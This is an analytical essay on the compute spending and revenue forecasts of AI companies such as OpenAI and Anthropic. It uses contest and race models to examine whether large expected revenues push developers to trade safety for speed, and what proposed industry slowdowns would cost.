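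The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, which some reports described as an $800 billion cut, is partly a difference in timing, because the smaller figure stops in 2030 and the larger one runs to about 2033. Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion would come to $875 billion in the first five, and less if spending starts low and rises. Some of the announced deals were also never firm. Nvidia's promise to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI was a letter of intent, and it shrank to a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

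OpenAI's February 2026 forecasts add up to roughly $680 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, so even $600 billion of spending on compute would have taken almost nine tenths of it. By comparison, compute and infrastructure took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

The plan grew again within months, from $600 billion to $750 billion of compute spending, according to a July report by Hess (2026), *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A presentation from the same month, described by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, gives a figure of $856 billion, perhaps because it counts buildings and other infrastructure as well as compute. The presentation also forecasts $350 billion of revenue in 2030, up 23% from the February forecast, and a total cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, compared with $179 billion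 when February's yearly figures are added up.

The public doesn't know how much of the $750 billion or $856 billion OpenAI has to pay if its sales fall short, as its run rate did in the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI expects that a company in this position would at least build less. A shortfall could also hurt other companies that have borrowed money assuming OpenAI will grow quickly enough to pay them.

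### The cost of ordering too much or too little

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic's revenue would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027 if it kept growing tenfold annually, but that he couldn't order that much compute. If he did and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Being "just off by a year" about the growth rate would be enough to bankrupt him. Fortune (2026) quotes the same remarks, which match the published transcript.

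The arithmetic is right, but the example is extreme because the order commits all of the company's expected revenue. A company that committed half of its expected revenue could earn a fifth less than forecast and still pay for its compute.

Amodei also gave a simplified model of a healthier company. It spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half to train new models, and has $150 billion in revenue, or $3 for every dollar of compute that serves customers. Suppose a company like this has sales of $50 billion and expects them to triple to $150 billion. It orders $100 billion of compute for the next year and has $20 billion of other costs. If sales only double to $100 billion, it loses $20 billion instead of making $30 billion.

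Suppose the company expects sales to double and orders $67 billion of compute, but demand triples. It can turn customers away, take compute from training, or rent more at short notice, at a price assumed to be 50% higher. The table shows the results in billions of dollars.

| Sales expected | Demand | What the company does | Sales | Compute bill | Profit | Compute for training, at contract prices |
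|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | Follows its plan | 150 | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| 150 | 100 | Uses the spare compute for training | 100 | 100 | −20 | 67 |
| 100 | 150 | Turns customers away | 100 | 67 | 13 | 33 |
| 100 | 150 | Takes compute from training | 150 | 67 | 63 | 17 |
| 100 | 150 | Rents more at short notice | 150 | 92 | 38 | 33 |

Ordering too little looks much better in the first year, since the company makes a profit whatever it does. The highest profit in the table comes from a forecasting mistake. Amodei told Patel that a company makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it. But ordering too little hurts the company in later years, because the company that took compute from training has only half of the planned amount left for its next model, and the one that turned customers away has sent them to its rivals.

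A company that orders too much computing can lose money for as long as the contract lasts. If its annual sales reach $150 billion one year late, it loses $20 billion. If they stay at $100 billion throughout a five-year contract, it loses $20 billion each year, for a total of $100 billion, which is twice its annual sales when it placed the order.

Anthropic's results in 2026 are consistent with ordering too little compute. It made an operating profit in the second quarter and spent $5 billion on expensive short-term compute in the third. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he saw only about a one-in-ten chance of slower growth.

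In Amodei's model, a company interested only in average profit would order far more. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy newspapers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. An extra dollar of compute for customers earns $2 of profit if somebody needs it and loses $1 if nobody does. The best order covers demand up to the percentile

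2 ÷ (2 + 1) ≈ 67%.

Stopping at the 10th percentile makes sense only if a company considers bankruptcy far worse than lost sales, or if it can get more compute later. But Amodei may have meant only that Anthropic must be able to pay its bills in the slow scenario. Anthropic could then order more compute whenever it raised money, because the cash could cover the shortfall if growth were slow. This may partly explain why its commitments grew so much in a year when it raised well over $100 billion.

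### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell compute to OpenAI, provided $80 billion of the $110 billion in funding that OpenAI announced in February 2026. Anthropic has similar arrangements. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. The investment firm inter.capital reports that in April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion, most of it only if Anthropic reached certain milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Amazon therefore expects at least $4 of sales for every dollar it invests.

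A supplier's investment in an AI company is weaker evidence that the company's forecast is sound than an ordinary investor's, because the supplier gets some of the money back through sales. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI company, which spends the money on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker gets $7 billion back as gross profit, so it makes money if the shares are worth more than $3 billion. It could still make money at a valuation three times too high, while an ordinary investor who paid the same price would lose two thirds of the investment.

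This calculation works only if the chip maker would not have sold those chips otherwise. When chips are scarce, another customer would have bought them, so the chip maker's investment brings it no extra sales. Suppliers also know more than most investors, because they can see how much compute their customers use. If a customer fails, they lose money on both the shares and the unpaid bills, so they have good reasons to study its forecasts carefully.

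Lenders have less reason to check a company's revenue forecast when another company guarantees the debt. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a financing company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company owes about $35 billion, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of it. The lenders of that $29 billion rely mainly on Broadcom's ability to pay, so they have little need to assess Anthropic's sales.

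Investors can also mistake the same forecast for two pieces of evidence. Amazon's cloud business had about $578 billion of signed but undelivered orders at the end of September 2026, according to Sean, and Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up 19% of them. Anthropic placed its order because it expects high sales, so that part of the total reflects its own forecast and isn't independent evidence that demand for AI is strong.

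Some of the money can return as revenue. Forlini notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy Anthropic's models, as well as investing in the company, supplying it and competing with it. These companies employ many programmers, so the purchases may be sensible, but an investor that also buys a company's product can help it meet its forecast. SoftBank's $867 million of purchases made up almost 7% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025.

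### Whether revenue follows compute

OpenAI argues that more compute brings in more revenue. In January 2026 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's ability to serve customers directly tracks its available compute. She gave figures for three years:

| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualised revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per gigawatt ($ billion) |
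|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over 20 | about 10.5 |

The match is close, but three data points can't show whether compute increased revenue or revenue increased compute. More compute brings in revenue if customers are waiting for it, or if it trains a better model that more people want to pay for. Higher revenue also makes it easier to raise money and buy compute. A popular product such as ChatGPT could have increased both. Any two quantities that triple every year stay in the same proportion, even if neither affects the other.

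Anthropic's accounts are evidence against a fixed relationship between compute spending and revenue. Parekh calculates that the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. In the year to that quarter, its compute costs quadrupled while its revenue grew almost fifteenfold. In the third quarter, however, compute costs grew faster than revenue, rising by 77% compared with 47%.

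Compute clearly matters when a company has too little of it. Anthropic would hardly have paid extra for short-term capacity in the third quarter if it had no use for it. OpenAI's suggestion that future compute will bring in revenue at the same rate is the weaker part of its claim, because new capacity goes first to customers who were already waiting for it, and after that the company has to find new ones.

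Delays unrelated to demand would provide a better test. Sean mentions that some of the chips Microsoft rents from other companies are arriving late. Suppose a late power connection delayed capacity for one AI company but not for a rival. If the first company's sales slowed during the delay and recovered when the capacity arrived, that would be good evidence that compute was causing the sales.

The claim also affects how much to trust a forecast. If a company calculates its future revenue by multiplying the compute it plans to buy by $10 billion per gigawatt, it can raise its forecast by planning to buy more, then use the higher forecast to justify the purchase. Between February and July 2026, OpenAI raised its planned compute spending by at least 25% and its revenue forecast for 2030 by 23%. These increases are consistent with that method, but a company that expected more customers would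 also raise both figures.

### How much revenue the industry would need

The consulting firm Bain & Company estimates in *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025) that the industry would need $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2030 to justify its spending on data centres. According to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific's *AI demands could drive USD $500 billion annual data centre spend* (2025), the estimate is based on investment of $500 billion a year, which would equal a quarter of sales.

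In the autumn of 2026, Bain raised its estimate of the required revenue to $6 trillion a year by 2031, according to Wilkins (2026) in *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink*. If Bain still assumes that investment equals a quarter of revenue, it now expects about $1.5 trillion of investment a year. The estimate tripled because companies plan to build much more, not because Bain expects customers to spend three times as much.

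Amodei's rough figures give similar amounts. He told Patel that the industry might build 300 gigawatts of compute in 2029, with each gigawatt costing $10 billion to $15 billion a year. The total would be $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, and revenue would have to be at least that high to pay for it.

The revenue the industry needs is different from the revenue anyone expects. Bain's 2025 estimate included an $800 billion shortfall. Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025) presents this as a forecast that revenue will probably reach only $1.2 trillion. But Bain says in its press release that the money falls short even after counting savings from AI. The $1.2 trillion therefore seems to be partly an estimate of what customers could afford, and they may choose to spend less.

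For 2030, OpenAI forecasts $350 billion of revenue, and Goldman Sachs forecasts $685 billion for Anthropic and $322 billion in AI revenue for SpaceX. These forecasts add up to about $1.4 trillion, less than a quarter of the revenue Bain says the industry would need in 2031. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese companies would have to supply the rest. The comparison is rough because Bain may count the same money twice, once when a customer pays OpenAI and again when OpenAI pays a cloud company.

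Epoch AI calculated that AI would add $2.2 trillion of value a year if it made people 10% more productive at work they can do on a computer, which accounts for about a fifth of the world's $110 trillion annual output. Even if AI companies kept all of that value, they would have little more than a third of the $6 trillion Bain says they need. The industry could reach $6 trillion only if AI became much more useful than Epoch AI assumed.

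Wilkins writes that this goal moved $20 billion further away when OpenAI's run rate turned out to be closer to $50 billion than $70 billion. The correction lowered an estimate of current sales by a third of 1% of Bain's figure, but it didn't change how much revenue the data centres would need. The revenue needed will fall if companies respond to weak sales by building less. They can easily cut plans they have only announced, but not capacity they have already promised to pay for.

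## Whether large expected revenues make companies race

Companies that have promised to pay for years of compute need customers to choose their models over rivals' models. That could make them race, which means developing capabilities faster and less cautiously because rivals might get there first. A high revenue forecast might add to the pressure by making first place look more valuable. In economic models of such contests, a larger prize makes companies spend more, but it doesn't always make them less careful.

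### A contest for one prize

Suppose that n companies compete for a prize worth V, and each company's chance of winning is its share of everyone's spending. A company that spends x while its rivals together spend Y makes an average profit of

V · x/(x + Y) − x.

One more dollar of spending raises the first term by V · Y/(x + Y)², so the company keeps spending until that gain falls to one dollar. If the companies are all alike, each spends the same amount and Y = (n − 1)x. Then

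V(n − 1)x / (n²x²) = 1, which gives x = V(n − 1)/n².

With two companies, each spends a quarter of the prize, which is $50 billion for a $200 billion prize and $200 billion for an $800 billion prize. Either way, each has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if both had spent one dollar.

The prize in the model is profit rather than revenue. If OpenAI took in the $284 billion a year that it forecast for 2030 and kept a quarter of it as profit, it would earn $71 billion a year, or about $710 billion over ten years. OpenAI's forecast for 2030 rose 63% within about a year. Spending in the model rises in proportion to the prize, so that increase would justify 63% more spending if profit margins stayed the same. When the prize is $800 billion, adding a third company reduces each company's spending from $200 billion to $178 billion but raises total spending from $400 billion to $533 billion.

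A company can spend more without racing, for example on careful testing if that helps it win customers. The model also assumes the winner takes everything.

### How much the winner takes

Suppose instead that the companies split most of the market equally however much they spend, and compete only for a fraction w of it. If there are n companies and the market is worth V, each spends wV(n − 1)/n². If w is a quarter, two companies in a market worth $800 billion spend $50 billion each, the same amount they would spend competing for a winner-takes-all prize of $200 billion.

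Sharing the market weakens the incentive only if a company's share doesn't depend on what it spends. If the market divides in proportion to spending, a company that does half the spending gets half of V for certain instead of a 50% chance of all of it. Its average profit is the same, and so is the amount it should spend.

A single company seems unlikely to dominate the AI market for long. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, argues that AI products have few network effects, meaning they don't become much more useful as more people join, and that rivals quickly copy or reverse-engineer new methods. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026, which supports this. But if customers can leave easily, a company also has to keep up with its rivals' latest models to keep its existing revenue.

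*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the value of a head start could matter. In Gan's model, three companies develop AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. In the main case, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

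| | Months from start to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race, main case | 18 | 75% |
| A lead counts twice as much | 15 | 81% |
| A lead counts half as much | 29 | 49% |
| A lead doesn't affect who wins | 55 | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all | 69 | 6% |

These figures are illustrations rather than predictions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their compute into research, then chose how much a lead counts so that the model would produce that result. The model therefore can't show that a commercial prize drives real companies. It also leaves out what companies earn from customers during the race, which is what revenue forecasts estimate.

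### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models in which AI developers choose how careful to be. Each developer has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

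In the model, a developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the developer's "enmity" toward the rival. For companies, e can represent the advantage of being first, as it does in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a developer cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s·e, so the gain is ε·s·e/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if it was going to win anyway, which is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

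s = μ/(en).

With two companies and μ = 0.5, each chooses a safety level of 0.25 if the market is winner-takes-all (e = 1), so the chance of disaster is 75%. If the winner gets 60% of the market and the loser 40%, coming second is worth two thirds as much as winning, so e is one third. Safety then rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%.

### Whether a bigger prize reduces caution

The size of the prize doesn't appear in that formula. Doubling the market doubles both what a company gains by winning and what it loses in a disaster, so the two effects cancel out. The same happens in Gan's model if the prize and the rest of each company's value grow in proportion.

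The result changes if the company also counts a harm that doesn't grow with its revenue, such as injuries to other people or a large fine. Call the harm D and the value of winning V. Cutting safety by ε now costs ε(V + D)/n, while the gain from winning is ε·s·e·V/μ, so

s = (μ/en) × (1 + D/V).

For two companies with μ = 0.5 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Harm that each company counts | Prize of $200 billion | Prize of $800 billion |
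|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| $200 billion | 50% | 69% |
| $800 billion | 0% | 50% |

Larger expected revenues affect how reckless a company is if it cares about harm to others or expects to pay for the damage it causes. They have no effect on a company that cares only about its own business, because competition already determines how reckless that company is. High forecasts may therefore have the most effect on the companies that try hardest to be careful.

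Liability has limits, though, because once the damage exceeds everything a company owns, any further harm costs its shareholders nothing. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn* (Dina, 2026).

Revenue growth can also matter more than its level. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Suppose that profits rise by 10% a year if both companies advance at full speed, and that safety research advances half as fast as they do. Keeping pace with safety is then better for both than racing forever if racing carries an effective disaster risk of at least

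(1 − 0.5) × 10% = 5% a year.

If profits grow by 20% a year instead, the threshold doubles to 10%. Multiplying profits by ten at every date doesn't change the threshold. So a forecast should encourage racing if it leads companies to believe that better models will bring in much more revenue, but not if they learn from it only that the market is large.

Economists disagree about whether a big enough danger stops a race. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which companies hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that fear of coming second can keep competitors racing however large the catastrophe would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can watch each other and respond, which makes restraint easier, so whether danger stops a race depends heavily on what rivals know about each other.

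### What rivals learn from a leaked forecast

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowledge is dangerous. With μ = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each company knows | Two companies, e = 1 | Two companies, e = 0.5 | Five companies, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 75% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 83% | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's | 83% | 67% | 83% |

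When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind and can relax if it is far ahead.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the competitor with the highest score always wins. It finds that publishing everyone's capability is usually safer than leaving each competitor to know only its own, because those who learn that they are far apart compete less. Publishing is more dangerous only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. The competitors in the paper are states developing a military technology, but the same reasoning applies to companies.

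Rivals learn little about potential revenues from a leaked forecast, because they have their own forecasts and know that Anthropic and SpaceX have told investors about markets worth tens of trillions of dollars. News about a competitor's position is more likely to change what they do. For nine days in the autumn of 2026, the disputed $70 billion run rate made OpenAI appear level with Anthropic, when it was probably about 30% behind. If a lead is very valuable, the race became more dangerous because it looked closer than it was. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a competitor that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability.

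But revenue is a poor measure of capability, and rivals can learn more by testing each other's products on the day of release. They can't see the models that a company uses only internally. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay before those capabilities become visible makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Rivals can't learn about those capabilities from a leaked revenue figure, because customers can't pay for a model that hasn't been released.

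### Evidence of commercial pressure

In a fundraising presentation that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, Anthropic wrote that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A start-up asking for billions of dollars has good reason to tell investors that they must act now, so the presentation is better evidence of what Anthropic thought would persuade them than of what it believed. Anthropic has since overtaken a company that was well ahead of it, which suggests that leads in this business don't last as long as it predicted.

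In December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI staff, the *Wall Street Journal* and The Information reported. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. OpenAI gave up some early revenue to protect its position, which fits competing for future customers better than simply pursuing sales. The memo is good evidence that OpenAI was hurrying, but the reports did not show that it cut any safety testing.

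In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to automate AI research, the most sensitive kind of AI development, and it will not slow down on its own. Prospectuses list every risk lawyers can identify, so the warning about losing to rivals is partly routine. The statement about slowing down is more informative, because Anthropic presents itself as the cautious company and could have promised investors that it would move more slowly.

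In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this could happen because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. The report also says there is little evidence on how well the developers' voluntary safety measures work over time.

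These examples show that companies watch their rivals closely and hurry because of them. None shows that a company became less careful because it or a competitor raised a revenue forecast. Showing this would require comparing internal records of decisions about testing and release dates with what managers expected to earn at the time.

### Reasons to doubt that revenue drives the race

Customers have reasons to pay for caution. A bank will not give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent sometimes deletes them, so a company with large business sales has a lot to lose from unreliable models. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts, expected developers to want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" because of the backlash. OpenAI reportedly held back GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds even while trying to meet a demanding sales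 target.

This works best for harms that customers notice. If a model helps somebody attack a third party, the victim isn't the customer and may never find out which model the attacker used.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can lead competing companies to release AI too early, but that they may also wait to learn from a rival's mistakes.

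Revenue can also pay for safety research. A company that barely covers its compute bill has little to spare for work that brings in no customers. But Gan's model suggests that some of this benefit would be lost. If every company has to put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, the companies respond by raising the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would have fallen further if they had kept to their old pace.

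Leaders of AI companies also cite motives other than money. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits. Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some room to act on such motives, because the company has to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose. According to Nolan, Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that staff may leave if they come to believe that the company isn't living up to its safety values. However, a sincere belief that one's own company is the safest can also be a reason to hurry.

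States might race even without expecting revenue. The Manhattan Project wasn't meant to make money, yet it went ahead while Edward Teller was worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly attribute this to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that governments should race, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium, depending on how large the winner's advantage is. But if governments do decide to race, lower revenue forecasts would mainly change who funds AI development.

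The strongest argument that expected revenue makes companies race is that companies, not governments, currently fund most frontier AI, and investors give them the money because they expect large sales. Without those expectations, the companies could not afford to develop AI this fast, whatever their leaders wanted. Revenue forecasts therefore probably contribute to a fast race more by attracting the investment it requires than by making companies want to win.

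### What companies do after a shortfall

If investors fund a company because of its revenue forecasts, disappointing sales should slow it down. The company can raise less money, its suppliers become nervous, and it has to choose between serving customers and training its next model.

A company in serious trouble may do the opposite. Suppose it owes $60 billion. A careful plan would leave it worth $50 billion, all of which would go to its creditors. A reckless plan has an even chance of leaving it worth $90 billion or nothing. The reckless plan leaves the company worth less on average, $45 billion, but gives shareholders an average of $15 billion instead of nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that managers of AI start-ups probably feel this kind of pressure to survive despite their companies' high valuations.

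In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs to test how people behave when they are losing. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied.

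Players whose opponent had just chosen the unsafe option had about 80% higher odds of choosing it themselves. When both had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect barely passed the usual statistical test, and only in one version of the analysis. Players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent showed a slight reverse pattern, taking more risk when they were ahead. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and both of the hypotheses they had registered failed. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence, though the influence of an opponent's last move looks fairly solid.

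Models of competition between states also have mixed results. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a competitor that is behind doesn't use a risky technology before catching up if the rivalry is moderate or the competitor isn't very capable. In the same model, a wider gap between rivals raises the risk when they are very hostile and lowers it when they aren't.

A revenue shortfall is more likely to slow a company than to make it gamble, unless the shortfall threatens the company's survival. OpenAI's shortfall in late 2026 probably wasn't severe enough to make it desperate, since it reportedly had $130 billion on its balance sheet. The danger would be greater if its sales stayed flat until that money ran low and it still had compute bills to pay.

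### What slowing down would cost

In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Next Web reported that at the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

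The simple contest shows why a company might want such an agreement but refuse to slow down alone. In the table, two companies compete for a $200 billion prize. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | A spends | B spends | A's average profit | B's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A halves its spending alone | 25 | 50 | 42 | 83 |
| Both halve their spending | 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
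| They agree, but A cheats | 46 | 25 | 84 | 46 |

Both companies gain by slowing together, but each would gain more by cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, quotes Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge wouldn't hold, and that the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, wouldn't slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

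The revenue at stake depends on how much of a company's growth comes from new models. Suppose that all of it does, that Anthropic's sales are growing by 70% a year, and that one 90-day wait delays everything by 90 days. Sales in each later year would be lower by

1 − 1.7^(−90/365) ≈ 12%.

Waiting before one new generation of models would reduce Anthropic's forecast of about $195 billion for 2028 by $24 billion. If every company waited, most of that revenue would arrive later instead of going to rivals. If Anthropic waited alone and also lost a fifth of its remaining sales to rivals (an invented share), its 2028 revenue would be $58 billion below the forecast. The real losses would probably be smaller, since customers also take time to find uses for existing models. But the losses would add up if companies waited before every new generation, and two waits would reduce revenue by 23%.

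OpenAI's suspended model gives a rough estimate of how much revenue a company loses by delaying a model. If OpenAI's run rate had grown steadily towards $70 billion instead of staying at $50 billion, it would have earned about $1 billion more in October and November. Even if the suspension caused the entire shortfall, which is unlikely, the two-month delay would have cost OpenAI about 3% of its expected revenue for the year.

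Slowing research could even raise sales for a while. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, points out that chips no longer needed for research can serve customers if there is enough demand. In Amodei's simplified model, each dollar of compute for customers brings in $3, so moving $10 billion of compute from research to customers would bring in $30 billion, more than the estimated loss from one shared delay. A company that slowed research alone could do the same, but its customers would have less reason to stay once a rival released something better.

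Critics see self-interest in the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an uncontrolled race for market share and investors' cash is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning it. Limits can benefit a leader by freezing everyone's position, or a company that has fallen behind by holding back the leader, and OpenAI made its proposal after two months of flat sales. These motives are a reason to examine who writes the limits, but they do not show that limits would fail.

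The higher profits in the third row of the table also worry antitrust lawyers, because competitors who agree to invest less can earn more while their customers wait longer for better products. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't have to wait for one.

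A law that bound every company would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. American courts also generally protect the right to lobby for such a law. Cheating would be harder than under a private pledge. But a company would still lose sales to any foreign rival the law didn't cover, and large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones.
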